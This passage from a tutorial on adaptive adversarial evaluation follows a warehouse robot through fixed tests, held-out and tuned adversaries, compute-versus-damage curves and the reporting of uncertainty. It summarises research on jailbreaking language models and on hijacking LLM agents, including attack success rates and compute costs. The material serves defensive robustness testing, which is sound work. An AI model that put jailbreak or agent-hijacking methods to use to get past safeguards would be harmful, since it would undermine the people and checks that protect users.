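Next, the evaluators save version 5 of the robot, including its weights, the software that cleans its sensor readings and the rule for randomising its actions. Nobody changes any of these during the evaluation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete. If the developers change the defence in response, the attacker has to account for the new version.

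Some agents keep learning in use, and then the evaluators have to specify how. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, describe an agent that holds several policies and picks one at random at the start of each episode, giving more weight to those that have earned more. With k policies, a highest possible return of H and T episodes, its expected return per episode falls short of its best single policy by at most

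2H √(k ln k / T)

With five policies, this guarantee comes within 10% of the highest possible return only after about 3,200 episodes. A test of 300 episodes could therefore end before the agent has adapted. A test that starts after adaptation could overstate the agent's performance if real attackers would arrive without warning. For such an agent, the evaluators fix the learning rule, the starting weights and the number of episodes in advance, let the adversary change tactics during the test, and report results for the whole test.

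### Run the fixed tests

The robot then faces three fixed tests: random noise on its readings, a gradient attack with published settings, and the adversary that did the most damage to version 4. These tests take little compute, and if the robot did badly enough on them, it would go straight back for more training. They are also a baseline for measuring how much adaptation adds.

In a trial run of 40 trips, the gradient attack causes no collisions. How high could its true collision rate still be? If each trip has an independent probability p of ending in a collision, the chance of 40 clean trips is (1 − p)^40. This chance falls to 5% when

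p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

At 95% confidence, the trial run is therefore consistent with a true collision rate of up to 7.2%. If there are no collisions in a large number of trips, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trips, so 300 trips without a collision would lower it to about 1%. When the evaluators extend the test to 300 trips, the gradient attack causes six collisions, a rate of 2%.

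Random tests are a poor way to find very rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An adversary may find one much sooner because it searches for failures.

Fixed benchmarks do some things better than adaptive tests. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested agents in two simulators under 192 combinations of attack and defence. Every agent faces the same attacks at the same strengths, so differences between agents don't depend on the evaluator's skill at building adversaries. Other researchers can rerun the tests to check the results. The benchmark also showed, without needing a strong adversary, that some common defences can do more harm than the attacks they are supposed to stop.

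A defence that averages the last three observations did consistently well on this benchmark. But the attacks are designed to find changes that mislead the agent's network, without accounting for the averaging, so an attacker who knew about it might do considerably better.

For image classifiers, the usual standard is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that tests at a single attack strength are fragile and can make a failed attack look like robustness. The warehouse evaluators could repeat their fixed tests at 2, 5 and 10 cm with little extra effort.

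### Train adversaries from old ones and from scratch

The adversary saved from version 4 causes collisions on 4% of trips. When the evaluators train five copies of it further against the frozen robot, the best copy reaches 12%. They also train 15 adversaries from random weights, and the best of these reaches 18%.

Continuing to train an old adversary shows whether the developers repaired an earlier weakness or blocked only one way of exploiting it. Training one from scratch, or from an early checkpoint, can find a different attack. In Go, one restarted adversary found a weakness that didn't involve the rings its predecessor had used.

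### Hold back one family of adversaries

The evaluators then test the robot against a type of adversary it never faced in training. Carlini and colleagues consider it dangerous to train and test with the same attack, even if it is the strongest one known. Training tunes the agent against that attack, so another attack may now be more effective against the agent.

The robot trained against adversaries that choose the false readings directly. The held-out family instead learns which of the robot's actions have bad long-run results, then searches for readings that trigger them. With published settings, it causes collisions on 9% of trips.

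An attack family counts as different only if it searches differently. Carlini and colleagues mention two well-known image attacks that are nearly identical except for a random first step, so using both adds little. Adding an attack that searches differently matters more. For example, Andam and colleagues' simulated walker withstood two related kinds of learned adversary but not a value-based attack.

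Held-out adversaries, like test data, lose their value if the developers train on them. Once version 6 has trained against this family, the evaluators need a different family.

### Tune the adversaries for this agent

The held-out attack family did only moderate damage with its published settings, but those were chosen for other agents. The evaluators try 39 more combinations of learning rate, exploration and search length, and the most damaging one causes collisions on 43 of 100 trips. Andam and colleagues found that the best attack settings against one defence are often poor against another.

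All this tuning can take thousands of CPU-hours, which is a reasonable objection to it. Andam and colleagues saved some effort by screening agents before testing them fully. They first discarded agents that did poorly without an attack, then tried the rest against 20 randomly chosen adversaries, and ran the full set of attacks only on the agents that passed both screens.

Another way to save compute is to start from settings that worked on similar tasks. *WMAttack* (2026) does this for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. With a budget of B attack settings, it tries to choose c₁, …, c_B to maximise

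E[ max over i of U(cᵢ) ]

where U is a score for each setting. Only the best score counts, so it can make sense to try some risky settings along with safe ones. U also includes penalties for slow attacks and for attacks with variable results. The setting with the highest score may therefore not be the most damaging one, and for a lower bound on vulnerability the evaluators should go by damage alone.

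If the evaluators can test only ten adversaries, their results are still useful as long as they report that number. Before they treat a failed attack as evidence of robustness, they should check that the attack can succeed, for example on a deliberately weakened copy of the agent, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes.

### Plot damage against the attacker's compute

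A single success rate leaves out how much effort the attack took. The evaluators therefore repeat the search with smaller budgets and record the best adversary that each budget produces. They have the same figures for version 4:

| Compute for building the adversary | Trips with a collision, version 4 | Trips with a collision, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CPU-hour | 11% | 2% |
| 10 CPU-hours | 19% | 6% |
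| 100 CPU-hours | 23% | 17% |
| 1,000 CPU-hours | 24% | 34% |

Version 5 is safer against an attacker with up to 100 CPU-hours and less safe against one with 1,000. An evaluation that stopped at 100 would have shown an improvement. Version 4's curve has almost levelled off, but version 5's is still rising, so an attacker with a larger budget would probably find an even more damaging adversary. The budgets have to include the compute spent on failed runs and rejected settings, because a real attacker would need that compute too.

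*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for jailbreaks of language models. For each limit on the number of queries, it reports the share of harmful requests on which the attack had succeeded and the average number of arithmetic operations the attack had used. The curves show how much compute an attack needs to succeed on half the requests. The table compares Qwen3-4B, an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, with a version that had extra safety training.

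| Attack | Success within 10 queries, ordinary / safety-trained | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success, ordinary / safety-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 86% / 83% | 21.2 / 24.5 |
| Rewriting by another model | 98% / 75% | 31.3 / 44.8 |
| Gradient search | 36% / 67% | Not reached / 189.0 |

With safety training, the rewriting attack needed more compute and succeeded less often overall, though at very low compute the ordinary model resisted it better. The safety-trained model was more vulnerable than the ordinary model to the gradient search at every level of compute. On another model without safety training, the templates and the gradient search both eventually succeeded on every request, but the gradient search needed more than six times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate.

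These figures have limits. None of the three attacks was adapted to a particular defence, and Ehghaghi and colleagues expect adapted attacks to lower the measured robustness. The number of operations also doesn't reflect practical constraints such as memory and delay. Finally, the operations are counted separately for each request, whereas the warehouse attacker needs to produce an adversary only once and can then use it on every trip.

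Some critics object that adaptive evaluation assumes an attacker stronger than any real one. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker would have to get past well-protected sensors to falsify a robot's readings, and that even researchers struggle to train optimal adversaries. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that attackers weigh cost against payoff, so making an attack expensive can be as useful as making it fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* instead leaves the attacker's compute unrestricted, because it tests whether a defence works at all.

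The curve largely settles this dispute, since readers can look up the budget they consider realistic. They shouldn't set it too low, because once someone has used a lot of compute to find an attack, a later attacker can often copy it with almost none. Researchers used a great deal of compute to find the ring attack in Go, and a human expert then carried it out by hand. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised text against a model with half a billion parameters and reused it against one with 8 billion, where it succeeded on 15% of requests.

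Strong adversaries are also useful when nobody is likely to attack. If a thorough search can't find errors of 5 cm that make the robot crash, Carlini and colleagues would count this as strong evidence that random errors of that size won't make it crash either.

### Retest the worst adversaries on new episodes

The best tuned adversary caused 43 collisions in 100 trips, but the evaluators chose it because of that result. Suppose 50 adversaries all have a true collision rate of 10% and each gets 100 trips. Their measured rates will have a standard deviation of three percentage points, and the highest of the 50 will be about 17% on average. Evaluators who reported that figure would overstate the vulnerability by about seven points.

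Starting every adversary from the same 100 positions makes the comparison fairer, but the bias remains because one adversary may happen to suit those positions well. To avoid this, the evaluators run the chosen adversary, without further training, on 300 new trips. It causes 102 collisions, or 34%.

Ahmed reran a gradient attack on his path-finding robots from five random starts, with 30 episodes for each, and reported the lowest of the five success rates. If the true success rate were 80% for every start and the episodes were independent, the lowest of the five would average about nine points below the true rate. He used the same pool of seeds for every start, which may reduce this error. He also tested all three policies the same way, so the bias matters less for their ranking than for the success rates themselves.

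Picking the worst adversary separately for each trip is even riskier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting the best attack for each image, which works for a classifier that always gives the same answer. But suppose a robot has a 1% chance of an accidental collision on any trip, and 50 adversaries have no effect on it. If each adversary gets one trip from the same starting position, there is an almost 40% chance of at least one collision. The evaluators can still let the attacker choose an adversary for each starting position, as long as they test that choice on a new trip.

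A large increase in attack success can hold up on tasks that weren't used to develop the attack. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks on an agent built on a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude. The testers developed new attacks on a random subset of office tasks and tried them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so they didn't depend on quirks of the original office tasks.

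### Account for repeated attempts

A real attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Large numbers of attack attempts are realistic for language-model agents. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents.

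Attempts are often not independent, though, and this sometimes works in the agent's favour. CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 attempts at each task would almost certainly have succeeded. The likely explanation is that some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose half of cases are immune and the other half have a 2% chance per attempt. The average is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only 43% of cases.

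An attacker who learns between attempts can do much better than the formula suggests. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure, the attacker has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Forty early failures would then be poor evidence about the next 40 attempts, because the attacker would have improved.

For the same reason, the attempts within one search don't count as separate trials in a confidence calculation. If evaluators run 40 independent searches of 250 attempts each and none succeeds, they have 40 trials, not 10,000. The true success rate per search could still be as high as 7.2%. Evaluators who use a trained adversary can avoid this problem by freezing the adversary before the final trips.

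### Report the tail, ordinary performance and uncertainty

The evaluators retest the best adversary from each part of the search and publish the following results. Each row covers 300 trips.

| Test of version 5 | Type | Trips with a collision | Range at 95% confidence | On-time deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Baseline | 0% | Up to 1% | 97% |
| Random noise | Static | 0% | Up to 1% | 96% |
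| Gradient attack, published settings | Static | 2% | 1% to 4% | 94% |
| Adversary saved from version 4 | Static | 4% | 2% to 7% | 92% |
| The same adversary with further training | Adaptive | 12% | 9% to 16% | 83% |
| New adversary of the type used in training | Adaptive | 18% | 14% to 23% | 77% |
| Held-out family, published settings | Adaptive | 9% | 6% to 13% | 86% |
| Held-out family, tuned | Adaptive | 34% | 29% to 40% | 58% |

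The collision rate is 4% in the worst static test and 34% in the worst adaptive one. The evaluators also report a tail average, which is the mean collision rate for the worst 5% of adversaries. Of the 60 adversaries they trained, the three worst cause collisions on 34%, 29% and 27% of new trips, so the tail average is 30%. Since all three rates are high, the worst result isn't due to a single outlier.

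A conclusion drawn from a small sample can reverse when the sample grows. In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, one training method had a 29% advantage in robustness over another with a sample of 18, but was slightly worse with a sample of 29.

Worst-case scores also leave out ordinary performance, so the table includes on-time deliveries. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls a defence impractical if it stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour, and finds that most published evaluations don't report how much legitimate behaviour is flagged.

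Liu and colleagues object that training for the worst case often lowers performance when the attack is weak or absent. Andam and colleagues' results for Hopper, the one-legged robot, show how much this can matter. Their own method, Advis, earned 2,600 points without an attack and 1,569 under the worst one. An agent trained with the smoothness loss earned 3,555 and 1,129. If a share q of all episodes comes under the worst attack, the second agent earns more on average unless

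q > (3,555 − 2,600) / [ (3,555 − 1,129) − (2,600 − 1,569) ] ≈ 68%

Advis therefore has the higher average return only if attacks are very common. But the average is a bad guide to the choice if a single fall could injure someone. The evaluators can't make it for everyone who might use the robot, so they publish both columns.

If a competitor runs the same protocol on its own robot and finds a worst collision rate of 25%, we can't conclude that its robot is safer than version 5. Each robot was tested against a different adversary, and each rate is only a lower bound, so the competitor's robot could have a weakness that its evaluators missed.

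Evaluators can compare the two robots more fairly by testing each against the same families of adversary, with the same range of settings and the same compute. This shows how much damage a given effort does to each robot, though it doesn't settle which has the lower true vulnerability. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) treats the attacking model, the software around the agent and the search budget as part of the measurement, so a report has to state all three. If the robots have compatible sensors, evaluators can also test each robot against the other's worst adversary, and they can always add scores from a fixed benchmark.

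### Repeat after every update

The developers train version 6 against the adversary that caused collisions on 34% of trips. In a new test, that adversary causes none in 300 trips. But when the evaluators repeat the search with a new held-out family, they find another adversary that causes collisions on 11% of trips. If they had only rerun the old adversary, they would have reported the problem as solved.

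After a small update, evaluators might run all the saved adversaries and train only the best few further. They would then repeat the full search before developers deploy a version. The shorter check supports a weaker claim than the full search because even a small update can move a weakness.

By version 8, no adversary causes a collision during the search. The evaluators pick the one that brought the robot closest to an obstacle and run it on 300 new trips, again without a collision. Their report could then include this sentence:

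> We trained 60 adversaries against version 8, using 1,000 CPU-hours in total. Each could change every distance reading by up to 5 cm. The most threatening one caused no collisions in 300 new trips, so its true collision rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. A more damaging adversary may exist.

The 1% applies to one adversary, not to the whole threat model. Maloyan makes a similar point about language models, where an attack success rate estimates vulnerability only to a fixed family of attacks. The evaluators can't call the robot secure, or say no attack within 5 cm would work, without a proof that covers every allowed change.

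A successful attack disproves the claim that the tested version of an agent is robust, but the method used to train that agent may still be worth developing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found ways to attack 13 published defences and explicitly declined to conclude that their techniques had no merit. Some versions of these techniques might improve robustness, but their developers would need a strong adaptive evaluation to show it.
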